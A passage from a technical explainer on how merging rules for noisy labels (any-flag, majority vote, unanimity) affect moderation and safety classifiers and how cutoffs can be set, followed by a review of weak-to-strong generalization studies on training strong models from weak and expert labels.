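A developer who uses the any-flag rule here therefore acts as if one miss were at least 83 times as bad as one false flag. That ratio may be reasonable for a bomb threat, but it is hard to justify for a rude comment. The threshold is high mainly because harmful items are rare. If half the items were harmful, any-flag would be the best rule whenever a miss was more than about 4.4 times as bad as a false flag.

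The any-flag rule also wrongly flags more harmless items as the number of labellers grows. If each labeller independently flags 5% of harmless items, the rule flags 14% of them with three labellers, 40% with ten and 51% with fourteen. In data sets where some items have more votes than others, the rule makes the most frequently checked items look the most harmful, even if they are no different from the rest.

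The any-flag rule adds less sensitivity and fewer false positives when the labellers' errors are correlated. Adding an identical copy of a labeller changes nothing, because the copy flags only what the original already flagged. The 99.6% sensitivity above depends on the three labellers missing different items.

### What a classifier learns from cautious labels

A classifier trained on any-flag labels will not necessarily make 1,540 false flags for every 9,500 harmless items. If the noise depends only on the true class, the formula for learned probabilities applies, with the merged labels' sensitivity and false-positive rate. η is still the true probability that an item with a given content is harmful.

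| Merged labels | Learned probability | True probability when the output is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Any-flag | 0.162 + 0.834η | 41% |
| Majority vote | 0.008 + 0.922η | 53% |
| Unanimity | 0.0001 + 0.574η | 87% |

With any-flag labels, the classifier outputs about 16% for obviously harmless items. This is well below a 50% cutoff, so it passes them all, even though 16% of them were labelled harmful. The false flags lower the effective cutoff to a true probability of 41%, so the classifier flags slightly more borderline items. Unanimity labels make it flag far fewer of them.

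Dropping disputed items has a milder effect than the unanimity rule. In the running example, the developer would keep 8,250 items, about three of them mislabelled. At a 50% cutoff, a classifier trained on these would flag items with a true probability of being harmful above 60%. However, the developer would lose 42% of the harmful items and 16% of the harmless ones, so the harmful share of the training data would fall from 5% to 3.5%.

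As with a single labeller's votes, if there is enough data and the noise depends only on the true class, the ranking of items stays the same under all of these rules, so a developer can get the same decisions from any of them by moving the cutoff. If a missed item is ten times as bad as a false flag, the developer should flag items above 9.1% probability. This requires a cutoff of 9.2% for a classifier trained on majority labels and 23.8% for one trained on any-flag labels. The usual 50% cutoff is therefore not nearly cautious enough, even with any-flag labels.

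With limited data, the any-flag rule makes the ranking less precise even when the developer corrects the cutoff, because its labels are noisier. For a group of similar items near the 9.1% threshold, estimating their true probability equally well takes about 2.7 times as many any-flag labels as majority labels.

### When flags cluster

False flags do more damage when they concentrate on one kind of item. In the earlier example, the model labeller wrongly flagged half of the harmless posts about border control. If the other two labellers treat these posts like any other harmless item, 53% of them receive a flag from at least one of the three labellers. A classifier trained on any-flag labels then learns to output 53% for these posts and flags all of them. Majority vote labels only 3.5% of them harmful, because a second labeller would have to make the same mistake.

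Majority vote has the opposite weakness, since it can miss threats that only one labeller recognises. Suppose some threats use a code that only the expert recognises. The expert flags 90% of them, while the contractor and the model labeller flag them no more often than they flag harmless posts.

| Kind of post | Labelled harmful by any-flag | By majority vote | By unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, about border control | 53% | 3.5% | 0.05% |
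| Coded threat that only the expert recognises | 91% | 13% | 0.5% |

At a 50% cutoff, a classifier trained on majority labels misses all the coded threats. At the 9.2% cutoff, it flags them and still passes the harmless posts about border control. A lower cutoff cannot help if the other two labellers never flag such threats, because the majority label is then always "harmless". For that kind of harm, the developer needs a rule that lets the expert decide the label alone.

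Akasukpe, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *IFRS Compliance Verification*, provide a real example of one labeller's bias. They asked GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro whether passages from companies' accounts met particular accounting requirements, with "complied", "not complied" and "not applicable" as the possible answers. On the 8,837 pairs of passage and requirement where the models disagreed and people supplied a final label, GPT-4.1 answered "not complied" 95.5% of the time, while people chose that label 15.8% of the time.

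If one "not complied" vote had been enough, at least 95.5% of these disputed pairs would have received that label. GPT-4.1 found 98% of the truly non-compliant pairs, but only 16% of its "not complied" answers were correct. Its bias towards that answer also made majority vote worse than Gemini alone, with a weighted F1 score of 67.1 compared with 71.3. The bias also appeared across all 20,000 pairs, not just the disputed ones, where an unusual voter will always stand out. In the full set, GPT-4.1 answered "not complied" on 47% of the pairs that the majority called "not applicable".

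Some groups of people can also flag a comment more often than others. If 30% of readers find a comment harmful and the rest do not, their disagreement may contain no error for merging to remove. The merging rule then sets how many people must object. If three randomly chosen readers label each comment, a classifier trained on any-flag labels and used with a 50% cutoff flags comments that more than 21% of readers find harmful. That threshold is 50% with majority labels and 79% with unanimity labels.

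*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) examined whose objections majority vote removes. The researchers modelled each group's judgements as readable rules, and found that most demographic groups had rules that picked out items the group considered unsafe but the majority had labelled safe. The researchers suggest adding the distinctive rules of underrepresented groups to the majority's model. This resembles an any-flag rule applied to groups, but a developer can read each rule before adding it. The developer could then accept a rule that identifies a slur unfamiliar to most labellers and reject one that flags every mention of a religion.

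### Redwood's injury classifier

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes an early safety project by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, that combined several cautious choices. The researchers wanted a language model to continue short stories without introducing an injury to any character. A classifier scored each proposed sentence, and the system rejected those that scored too high. Contractors labelled its training examples by answering "Yes", "No" or "Unsure" when asked whether the new sentence introduced an injury.

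The researchers resolved disagreements in this order:

1. If a member of Redwood's staff had labelled the example, they used that label.
2. Otherwise, they took the most common label.
3. If there was a tie, they took the more injurious label, ranking "Yes" above "Unsure" and "Unsure" above "No".

During training, they then treated every "Unsure" label as injurious.

The tie rule could affect only a small share of the training examples, because 89% of them had just one label. In the test data, two labellers disagreed on 0.4% of ordinary examples and 10.2% of those that contractors had written to fool the classifier. If the rates were similar in training, the rule changed at most about 1% of the labels. Treating "Unsure" as injurious could affect any example, including those with a single label.

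Two other choices probably mattered more. The researchers repeated injurious examples up to five times in the training data. Repeating them five times multiplies the odds of injury that a classifier learns by five, so a 50% cutoff corresponds to a probability of about 17% in the original data. The researchers also set very low cutoffs, rejecting any sentence scoring above roughly 0.2%.

On 100,033 test examples, the final classifier missed 2 of the 2,447 injurious ones and rejected 24.5% of the harmless ones, so only about one in eleven rejected examples was injurious. This many false rejections was acceptable because the story generator could try again, up to 100 times. People comparing filtered and unfiltered stories preferred the filtered ones 49.4% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss of quality. A moderation system can't try again in this way, because each false flag affects something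 a person wrote.

No experiment in the paper isolates the effect of the merging rule. The main experiments compare classifiers trained with different sets of adversarial examples. In smaller tests, Ziegler and colleagues repeated some examples more often and used different loss functions, but they did not train a classifier with "Unsure" counted as harmless or with ties broken the other way. They attribute much of the reliability to the strict thresholds. The result therefore supports a cautious threshold on a task where false flags do little harm, but it gives little support to cautious labels.

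### Treating "uncertain" as positive

Whether "unsure" should count as harmful depends on when labellers choose it. In the running example, harmless items outnumber harmful ones by 19 to 1. If missing a harmful item is ten times as bad as a false flag, and "unsure" is the only evidence, the item should be labelled harmful only if harmful items are at least 1.9 times as likely as harmless ones to be voted "unsure". A labeller who votes "unsure" mostly on badly written posts would not meet that condition.

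Irvin and colleagues (2019) tested this choice in *CheXpert*. They released 224,316 chest X-rays with labels for 14 findings, each of which could be positive, negative or uncertain. They trained models using several ways of handling the uncertain labels and compared the models on 200 studies that three radiologists had labelled. The table compares three of these methods by AUC, which measures how often a model ranks a positive scan above a negative one.

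| Finding | Positive labels | Uncertain labels | Uncertain ignored | Treated as negative | Treated as positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) | 15.6% | 15.7% | 0.818 | 0.811 | 0.858 |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 12.3% | 3.5% | 0.828 | 0.840 | 0.832 |
| Consolidation (fluid or other material in the air spaces) | 6.8% | 12.8% | 0.938 | 0.932 | 0.899 |
| Oedema (fluid in the lung tissue) | 26.1% | 6.2% | 0.934 | 0.929 | 0.941 |
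| Pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) | 40.3% | 5.0% | 0.928 | 0.931 | 0.934 |

Treating uncertain labels as positive gave the best result of the three for atelectasis and clearly the worst for consolidation. For consolidation, uncertain labels outnumber positive ones by almost two to one, so about 65% of the "positive" training examples had originally been labelled uncertain. Atelectasis also has many uncertain labels, yet the same treatment helped, plausibly because "uncertain" more often meant "probably present" for atelectasis than for consolidation. The other differences are small, and 200 studies are too few to support firm conclusions about them.

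These scores measure ranking, so moving the cutoff could not remove the differences. If the cautious labels had added noise that depended only on the true class, the ranking would have stayed about the same with this much data. The drop for consolidation suggests that the uncertain scans looked different from the positive ones, and that the model learned to recognise the wrong features.

A safety team could run the same test by having experts review a sample of "unsure" items from each category of harm. If most of these items turned out to be harmful for coded threats but harmless for dark humour, using one rule for both categories would be a mistake.

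### Keeping only unanimous labels

In *LionGuard*, Foo and Khoo (2024) of GovTech Singapore built a moderation classifier for Singlish, an English creole that existing tools handled poorly. GPT-3.5, Claude 2 and PaLM 2 labelled 138,000 forum comments as safe or unsafe. Foo and Khoo wanted labels they could trust, so they trained their main classifier only on the 99,597 comments (72.2%) on which all three models agreed.

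They had considered a fourth labeller, Llama 2, but it flagged nearly everything. On 200 difficult test comments, of which 143 were unsafe, it caught every unsafe one, but only 73% of its flags were correct, so it flagged about 196 of the 200. If one flag were enough to label a comment unsafe, adding Llama 2 would have made almost the whole data set unsafe. If the models had to agree unanimously, adding it would have barely changed which comments they all flagged, but they would have agreed on very few safe ones.

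Foo and Khoo chose unanimity over majority vote because unanimous labels agreed better with their own expert labels. That comparison is biased towards unanimity, since they calculated the scores only on comments where the models agreed, which were probably the easier ones. Unanimous labels were accurate on those comments, but this does not show that dropping the rest produces a better classifier.

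LionGuard outperformed three existing moderation tools on held-out comments. It scored 0.819 for ranking unsafe comments above safe ones, while the best of the others, OpenAI's Moderation API, scored 0.675. The test labels came from the same AI labelling process as the training labels, which gives LionGuard an advantage. All the models are also several generations old.

The human labels would have been difficult to merge cautiously. Ninety-five crowdworkers labelled 11,997 of the comments, with three workers for each comment, and all three agreed on only 52.9%. A rule that labels a comment unsafe if any worker flags it would have labelled most of the other 47% unsafe. Only about 6% of the full data set was unsafe according to the AI labels, even though Foo and Khoo had deliberately included many threads on controversial topics.

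Akasukpe and colleagues compared unanimous AI labels with human labels more directly. They trained a search model to match accounting requirements with relevant passages, using either 4,930 pairs on which the three AI models agreed or 1,616 pairs that people had labelled. The table shows how often two versions of the model returned a relevant passage. "Familiar" requirements appeared in the training data and "new" ones did not.

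| Training labels | Familiar, top 5 results | New, top 15 results |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1, human | 6.2% | 36% |
| Version 1, unanimous AI | 4.7% | 40% |
| Version 2, human | 7.8% | 32% |
| Version 2, unanimous AI | 5.7% | 48% |

Training on human labels gave better results on familiar requirements and training on AI labels gave better results on new ones, but the confidence intervals overlapped in every case. There were only 25 new requirements, so each counted for four percentage points of the score. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of who labelled the data, because the AI set was three times as large and the human set came entirely from pairs on which the AI models had disagreed, which are likely to be harder. The result supports using unanimous AI labels as a cheap source of extra data for this task, but it does not show whether they are as accurate as human labels.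 Nobody had checked the unanimous labels, and the nine AI judges in Kohli's tests were wrong on 9.1% of the items where they all agreed.

The unanimous labels did not help the final classifier decide whether a passage complied. Adding all 11,161 of them to its training data gave a weighted F1 of 81.0, compared with 81.7 for the best version without them. Easy examples may add little to the training of a classifier that is used on difficult ones.

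Dropping disputed items would also have removed much of the rarest category. The AI models had disagreed on 914 of the 1,461 pairs with a final label of "complied", so keeping only the unanimous pairs would have removed 63% of the "complied" examples, compared with 44% of the data overall. The running example has the same problem with harmful items, and so might any data set in which labellers find the rare category harder to recognise.

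### How much the merging rule changes the classifier

Newer studies that directly compare merging rules have mostly found small differences. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) trained classifiers on simulated votes from a mixture of labellers and tested them on clean labels. With three votes per item, majority vote and a reliability-weighted vote tied in 29 of 30 comparisons. With seven votes, the weighted vote beat majority vote by 0.6 F1 points, and the Dawid–Skene model beat the weighted vote by another 0.6. For a simpler classifier, every difference was below one point.

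*Distilling Directional Verification* (2026) found a similar pattern when four teacher models scored possible labels for a student model to learn from. Six ways of combining the scores differed by at most 2.33 percentage points in label accuracy. Changing what the teachers scored changed label accuracy by 12.5 to 16.7 points under all six. A developer may therefore gain more from improving the question or the instructions than from refining the merging rule.

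The retail comparison covers only rules that estimate the most probable label, and such rules usually give the same labels. In the running example, majority vote and a 50% cutoff on the probabilities differ on 78 items, while majority vote and any-flag differ on about 1,500. The small gains from reliability weighting are therefore poor evidence about conservative merging. A fair test would train two identical classifiers on the same items, one with any-flag labels and one with majority labels, set their cutoffs to give the same false-positive rate, and compare the harmful items each one misses. Neither the Redwood paper nor the LionGuard paper includes this test.

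Some rules fall between majority vote and unanimity. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) considers a supermajority rule that requires 75% of AI judges to agree, alongside majority vote and two filters designed for correlated errors. The paper's system chooses a rule based on the pattern of unlabelled votes. It uses the supermajority rule when it finds little sign of shared failures, and one of the filters when the judges seem to fail together, either in general or on a particular subgroup.

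### Accurate labels with a cautious threshold

Changing the cutoff can achieve most of what cautious labels do, so a developer can merge the votes as accurately as possible, train the classifier, and then choose a cutoff that reflects how much worse a miss is than a false flag. The team can later change the level of caution without relabelling or retraining. With majority labels, for example, it can lower the cutoff from 9.2% to about 2.6% if it decides that a miss is as bad as 50 false flags instead of ten. A team that has saved only any-flag labels cannot tell whether one labeller or all three flagged an item.

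Cautious labels still make sense when nobody can adjust the cutoff later, for example because the classifier returns only "harmful" or "harmless". They also make sense when one labeller recognises a kind of harm that the others never flag. In both cases, keeping the individual votes lets the developer try another rule.

The cutoff itself can come with a statistical guarantee. Conformal risk control sets it from a separate group of items that are known to be harmful, known as the calibration set. Let n be the number of these items and α the highest acceptable miss rate. The developer chooses the highest cutoff that satisfies

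(misses + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ α

With 500 harmful calibration items and a limit of 1%, this cutoff can miss up to four of them. If future harmful items come from the same source as the calibration items, the expected miss rate on them is at most 1%. The extra 1 in the formula allows for bad luck in a small sample. It also means no cutoff can guarantee a miss rate below 1 ÷ (n + 1), so a limit of 0.1% requires at least 999 harmful calibration items.

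*CRC-Screen* (Hasan, 2026) uses this method to screen orders for synthetic DNA. Five AI models each give an order a hazard score, and the system takes a trimmed mean by dropping the highest and lowest scores and averaging the other three. With scores of 0.05, 0.10, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.95, the result is 0.13. An any-flag rule with a cutoff of 0.5 would flag the same order because of the single score of 0.95. The system then combines the trimmed mean with two other signals, using only non-negative weights so that stronger evidence of a hazard can never lower the total. The caution comes from the last step, in which conformal risk control sets the cutoff.

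Hasan's system missed no hazards in ten tests, each on a family of organisms it had not seen, and wrongly flagged harmless items in only one. But each test had just 5 to 29 hazards, and the guarantee was much weaker than the observed results. Hasan had to add an allowance for the difference between the test items and the calibration items, which raised the certified limit on the miss rate to between 24% and 49%, with a target of 5%. An attacker who deliberately changes their behaviour could cause the same kind of problem for a moderation classifier.

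A guarantee on misses does not limit false flags. Hasan tested the method using only a signal that could barely distinguish hazardous items from harmless ones. The method met its target miss rate by lowering the cutoff until it flagged every harmless item in the tests, which made the screening useless.

Any-flag labels are also bad for calibration. In the running example, the rule labels 2,038 items harmful, of which 1,540 are actually harmless. A cutoff that misses at most 5% of the 2,038 can miss about 102. Even if all 102 were harmless, the classifier would still flag about 93% of the 1,540 harmless items. If those items are typical, it would flag about 93% of all harmless content. A few hundred carefully checked harmful examples are therefore far more useful for setting the cutoff than thousands of cautious labels.

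### Planning for the worst case

All these calculations use a single probability for each item. A developer who does not trust that number can use a range instead and choose the label with the smallest worst-case loss. Decision theorists call this a minimax rule.

Suppose the probability of harm lies between a low value L and a high value H, and a miss costs r false flags. Passing the item costs at most r × H, and flagging it costs at most 1 − L. The minimax rule therefore flags the item when

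r × H > 1 − L

The contractor and the model labeller flagged a post that the expert passed. The probability that the post is harmful is 41% if the labellers' errors are independent, but 4.4% if the contractor merely copied the model labeller's vote. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false flag, the expected loss, measured in false flags, is at most 4.1 for passing the post and 0.96 for flagging it. Under the minimax rule, the post is flagged because flagging has the lower maximum expected loss.

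The rule can become far too cautious when the range is wide. If the developer knows nothing about an item, L is 0 and H is 1, and the rule flags the item whenever a miss is even slightly worse than a false flag. Applying the rule to every poorly understood item would flag most of them, including items that no labeller had flagged.

Minimax regret is less extreme. It compares each choice with the one the developer would have made knowing the true probability, and minimises the largest possible difference in loss. With two labels, the rule flags an item when the midpoint of the range is above 1 ÷ (r + 1), which is 9.1% here. The disputed post has a midpoint of 23%, so both rules flag it.

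Minimax and minimax regret can disagree when the range of possible probabilities is mostly low but includes a high value. Suppose an untested labeller flags an item whose probability of being harmful could be from 0.5% to 12%. The worst-case cost is 1.2 for passing the item and just under 1 for flagging it, so the minimax rule flags it. The midpoint of the range is 6.25%, which is below the break-even probability, so minimax regret passes it. Checking some of the new labeller's flags against expert labels would narrow the range, and with a narrow enough range both rules give the same answer as the ordinary cost calculation.

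## Training a strong model on weak labels and a few expert ones

The classifiers discussed so far learn most of what they know about the task from their labels. But even before fine-tuning, a large language model may recognise a threat or a wrong answer more reliably than the contractors or older models that label its training data. The labels then mainly need to show the model which of its existing abilities to use, and labels with many mistakes may be enough for that. Weak-to-strong generalization, where the model becomes more accurate than its labels, relies largely on this existing knowledge.

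### The original experiment

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI ran the first large test, using models from the GPT-4 family. They wanted to know whether people could one day supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They had no such system to test, so they used a small model in place of the people and a large one in place of the future system.

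1. Fine-tune a small model on correct labels, then have it label new items. These are the weak labels.
2. Fine-tune a large model, the student, on the weak labels.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling.

They measured success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − weak labeller) ÷ (ceiling − weak labeller)

If the weak labeller is right on 70% of test items, the student on 80% and the ceiling model on 90%, the PGR is 10 ÷ 20, or 50%. A PGR of zero means the student is no better than its labeller.

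Students beat their labellers in almost every setting, but by very different amounts. On 22 language tasks, such as judging whether an answer to a science question is correct, PGR was above 20% even with the weakest labellers and often above 50% for the largest students. On chess puzzles, it was close to zero with the smallest labellers and could exceed 40% when labeller and student were closer in size. Reward models, which predict which of two chatbot answers people will prefer, had the worst results, with a PGR that was usually about 10% and almost never above 20%.

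Burns and colleagues then tried to make the student trust itself more. Their confidence loss adds a second term to the usual training loss. In the form that Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation*, give, it is

loss = (1 − γ) × loss against the weak label + γ × loss against the student's own current answer

The weight γ on the student's own answer starts at zero and rises during training. With the usual log loss, weighting the student's answer against the weak label is the same as training on a soft label that mixes the two. If the weak label is "harmless", the student currently answers "harmful" and γ is 0.7, the student trains towards a 70% probability of "harmful". Once γ passes 0.5, the student's answer counts for more than the weak label.

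With the smallest labeller and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It made results slightly worse for smaller students, whose own answers are less reliable. No method worked in every setting. On chess, training a series of intermediate-sized models, each labelling data for the next, worked better. For reward models, first fine-tuning the student on the text of the answers, without preference labels, added 10 to 20 points of PGR.

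### Which mistakes the student copies

A student that fitted its weak labels perfectly would repeat all of their mistakes and have a PGR of zero. Burns and colleagues found that when the student was much larger than the labeller, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell before the end of the first pass through the data, as it began to learn the labeller's errors. Stopping at the best moment would have raised PGR by about 5 points for reward models and 15 on the language tasks, but finding that moment requires correct labels.

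They also measured how often the student and labeller gave the same answer. A perfect student would agree with a 70%-accurate labeller on 70% of items, so a higher figure means the student has copied some mistakes. Agreement was often well above the labeller's accuracy, but larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, despite having more capacity to memorise them.

How much a student improves on its labels seems to depend heavily on how predictable the mistakes in them are. In one test, Burns and colleagues trained simple classifiers on a model's internal representation of science questions. When the labeller used a subset of the student's own features, the student could reproduce the labeller's mistakes and improved little on its labels. When they flipped labels at random, keeping the same overall accuracy, the student became much more accurate than its labels. Random mistakes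 average out in training, which is also why a classifier can recover threats that a contractor misses at random.

### Would human errors be easier to copy?

The analogy between small models and people has a flaw. A language model learns from enormous amounts of human writing, so it may be very good at predicting what a person would say, including that person's mistakes. It has had much less practice at predicting a small model's mistakes. A future system trained by people could therefore learn to answer as its human labellers would, and the 2023 results would then be too optimistic.

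Burns and colleagues raised this objection themselves and tested an extreme version. They added a sentence to every question that gave the weak labeller's answer, so the student could imitate the labeller by reading it. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002, or from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss. Real questions wouldn't include the labeller's answer, so real supervision should work better than this. But the test shows that a capable student can lose almost the whole benefit if the labeller's answers are easy enough to predict.

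The student may also have seen human answers to similar questions during its original training, which would make its knowledge unusually easy to bring out. Burns and colleagues partly addressed this with an image experiment. They used AlexNet, an old classifier with 56.6% accuracy, to label pictures for a newer model that had learned from images without category labels. The student reached 64.2%, compared with a ceiling of 74.9%, for a PGR of about 42%. Weak labels can therefore bring out knowledge that a model learned without category labels. AlexNet does not imitate human errors, so the experiment does not show how they would affect the student.

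Later results have been mixed. In *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (2024), fine-tuned strong models learned to reproduce the weak model's mistakes, which limited their accuracy. The confidence loss has also looked less impressive outside the original study. EleutherAI's follow-up experiments, *weak to strong*, found only possible signs that it helped consistently, and no such signs for the other changes tested.

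### Splitting a budget between weak and expert labels

In their main experiments, Burns and colleagues trained the student only on weak labels. In a smaller test, they fine-tuned the student on weak labels, froze it, and then used correct labels to fit a simple linear classifier to its internal representation. This classifier reached 78% accuracy on average, compared with 72% without the weak-label stage and 82% for full fine-tuning on correct labels. The weak-label stage had apparently made the right distinction easier to recover from the student's representation, even where the student's own answers were still wrong.

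A developer who can buy both weak and expert labels has to decide how many of each to get. In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) set notional prices of $1 for an expert label and 10 cents for a weak one. A small model, Qwen-1.5 with half a billion parameters, produced the weak labels, and the data sets' own correct answers served as expert labels. Mallen and Belrose fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on the weak labels and then on the expert ones, trying different ways to split each budget between the two.

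The table shows the best split at four budgets, averaged over three tasks. The last column gives approximate numbers of labels, calculated from the rounded shares.

| Budget | Accuracy | Share of labels that are weak | What the money buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| $65 | 70% | 100% | 650 weak |
| $257 | 77% | 90% | 1,200 weak, 135 expert |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% | 420 weak, 980 expert |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% | 4,097 expert |

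Mallen and Belrose divide the budgets into three regimes. In the quantity-dominant regime, up to about $64 here, a developer should buy only weak labels, because the student still has a lot to learn from each additional one. In the mixed regime, from about $256 to $512, splitting the budget works best, because the developer can afford enough weak labels for their benefit to level off, but not enough expert labels to train on alone. In the quality-dominant regime, from about $1,024, expert labels alone are enough.

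The best split at $1,025 still included 30% weak labels, so the upper boundary is less sharp than this suggests. But those labels accounted for only about 4% of the spending, compared with roughly half at $257.

Small changes to the training could matter as much as the split. Putting two labelled examples before each question raised accuracy from 70% to 75% with a $65 budget, and by one or two points at the two largest budgets. Whether those examples had correct labels made little difference. With a $257 budget, asking experts to label the items on which the student was least certain raised accuracy from 77% to 79%, but the experts had to wait for the first stage of training to finish. The confidence loss did not help at any of the four budgets.

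Two features of the experiment limit how widely these dollar figures apply. Mallen and Belrose trained the weak labeller on 8,000 correct labels and left the cost of those labels out of the budget. This is reasonable if the weak labeller stands in for a cheap contractor, but not if a developer has to build it from scratch. They also balanced their data, whereas 135 randomly chosen items labelled by experts in the running example would include only about seven harmful ones.

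### Larger models need fewer labels

Mallen and Belrose repeated the experiment with three student models on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, using weak labels that were 70.2% accurate. Neither 256 nor 1,024 expert labels reliably elicited Llama-3 8B's knowledge, but the same numbers elicited most of Llama-3 70B's. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% accuracy with about ten expert labels, the fewest that OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepted, so Mallen and Belrose found no budget at which weak labels were worth adding.

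Factors other than model size may affect the comparison with GPT-4o-mini. OpenAI had already trained that model to follow instructions, which may have made exam questions unusually easy for it, and its fine-tuning service may work differently from the procedure used for Llama. Mallen and Belrose call their evidence weak, but it suggests that the three regimes occur at smaller budgets as the student gets larger.

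Current models are far more capable than any of these. If such a model already does a task well, a developer may need only a few dozen expert labels, mostly to show where the boundary between the categories lies. Weak labels are more likely to be worth buying for tasks the model does not do well, or for rare categories that a few dozen labels would miss. Neither study tested those cases directly.

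### Averaging several weak labellers

A developer with several weak labellers could merge their labels with any of the rules from earlier sections before training the student. Cui and colleagues tested three approaches on SciQ, a set of science questions, with up to five small models labelling answers as correct or incorrect. Those models were 69% to 73% accurate. The student, Qwen-7B, reached 89.8% accuracy when trained on correct labels.

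The simplest approach is to calculate the student's loss against each weak label and take a weighted average of the losses. With the usual log loss, this is the same as training on the weighted average of the labels. The second is FlyingSquid, the label model that solves three-way equations.

The third approach, which they call Bayesian, has the student output two positive numbers, α₁ and α₂, that represent its evidence for "correct" and "incorrect". Its probability of "correct" is α₁ ÷ (α₁ + α₂), and the total shows how much evidence it has. The pairs (2, 1) and (20, 10) both give 67%, but the second claims ten times as much evidence. When a weak model chooses answer k, the main part of the loss is

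log(α₁ + α₂) − log αₖ

This is the ordinary log loss for the student's probability, so by itself it treats the two pairs alike. An added penalty discourages the student from assigning evidence to any answer that a weak label contradicts. When the weak models disagree, at least one label contradicts each answer, so the student learns to keep both numbers small.

The table shows the student's accuracy with each approach. The first row uses whichever single weak model produced the best student.

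| Weak labels | 3 models, plain | 3 models, confidence loss | 5 models, plain | 5 models, confidence loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 80.8% | 84.1% | 83.2% | 84.3% |
| Averaged losses | 81.6% | 83.1% | 83.2% | 85.3% |
| FlyingSquid | 80.9% | 82.5% | 83.2% | 85.5% |
| Bayesian | 81.9% | 85.0% | 83.1% | 86.6% |

The Bayesian approach did best with the confidence loss, but without that loss it did no better than plain averaging. With five models and no confidence loss, every merging method matched the best single labeller. Averaging three models with the confidence loss did worse than using the best one alone, as averaging also did for the panels of AI judges that Kohli tested.

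Any two of Cui and colleagues' weak models agreed on about 75% of the test items. The paper argues that agreement this low shows the models complement each other, but two models with 71% accuracy and independent errors would agree on only about 59%. The weak models therefore shared many mistakes, which may be why merging their labels helped so little by itself.

The same study extended the method to text generation, using a task in which the model extracts details such as a restaurant's name from a spoken request. The five weak models scored between 65.1 and 68.0, and the ceiling was 74.8. The Bayesian approach reached 72.1. Averaging the losses, without the confidence loss, reached 71.6, so most of the benefit again came from having five labellers rather than from the choice of method.

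PGR can be misleading in comparisons like these because it depends on the labeller as well as the student. On SciQ, the student that learned from OPT-1.3B had a PGR of 71%, compared with 68% for the one that learned from BLOOM-1B1. The second student was slightly more accurate, and its PGR was lower only because BLOOM-1B1 was the better labeller, which left a smaller gap to recover.

### Training labellers on each other's mistakes

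If weak labellers share too many mistakes, a developer with some correct labels can train them to differ. Agrawal, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *EnsemW2S*, adapted AdaBoost, a classic method that builds a strong classifier from a series of weak ones. It has four steps:

1. Train a small model on items with correct labels.
2. Find the tokens (words or parts of words) that it predicts wrongly, and give them more weight.
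3. Train another small model on a sample in which the heavily weighted tokens appear more often. Repeat this for up to five rounds.
4. To label a new item, add up the models' next-token probabilities, giving better models more weight.

The weight of a model with error rate ε is

α = log((1 − ε) ÷ ε) − log((1 − ε₀) ÷ ε₀)

where ε₀ is the error rate before any fine-tuning. If the untrained model gets 60% of tokens wrong, a model that gets 30% wrong has a weight of 1.25, and one that gets 50% wrong has a weight of 0.41. Ordinary AdaBoost would give the second model no vote, since it requires an error rate below 50%. The standard version for many categories has the opposite problem. It adds the logarithm of the number of categories minus one to every weight, which comes to more than 8 for a vocabulary of 4,000 tokens, so good and bad models would have nearly equal votes.

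Agrawal and colleagues used Qwen2.5-3B models as weak labellers and Qwen2.5-7B as the student. Half of each data set had correct labels and the other half had only weak ones, and the student trained on both halves.

| Data set | Correct labels only | Plus one weak model's labels | Plus the ensemble's labels | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (science questions) | 56.0% | 56.7% | 58.7% | 59.4% |
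| QuaRTz (cause and effect) | 83.5% | 85.0% | 88.1% | 88.8% |
| Math-MC (mathematics) | 62.9% | 62.9% | 65.0% | 65.9% |

Adding labels from a single weak model improved on the correct labels alone by 0 to 1.5 points. Replacing the single model's labels with the ensemble's added a further 2 to 3 points and brought the student close to its ceiling. The gains varied more when the correct labels covered only easy questions and the test questions were hard. They were 1.3 points on ARC, 2.4 on QuaRTz and 3.9 on Math-MC. This setup is closer to the situation that worries safety researchers, in which people can label only the items they understand.

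The ensemble of small models was slightly more accurate on all three data sets than a 7B student that had learned from only one of those models. Some of the benefit therefore comes from better labels and owes little to weak-to-strong generalization. The ensemble also takes more compute, because every weak model has to run for every token of every label.

### Sending each item to a specialist

All these methods combine the labellers' answers on the same item, which works badly if only one labeller is good at labelling that kind of item. *Co-Supervised Learning* (Liu and Alahi, 2024) instead chooses one labeller per item from a hierarchy known as a mixture of experts. In its test on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 categories, the top level is one generalist that covers every category. The levels below have two specialists with 500 categories each, four with 250, and eight with 125.

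Nobody tells the system which specialist suits which picture. It uses the student to decide:

1. Train the student on the generalist's labels.
2. For each picture, find the specialist that gives the highest probability to the student's current answer.
3. Take that specialist's label, which may differ from the student's answer.
4. Discard pictures where the specialist and the student disagree too strongly.
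5. Retrain the student, then go down a level and repeat.

A student can guess well which specialist to use even when it can't identify the object. For example, it might mistake a wolf for a husky but still send the picture to the dog specialist, which can tell the two apart. When every picture went to the right specialist, each doubling of the number of specialists raised label accuracy by more than 5 percentage points. The student's choices achieved about two-thirds of that improvement.

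Liu and Alahi report that eight specialists and the filtering step improved PGR on ImageNet by more than 15% over a single labeller. On DomainNet, where six specialists each handled one style of picture, such as sketches or paintings, the improvement was 17% with hard labels and 14% with soft ones.

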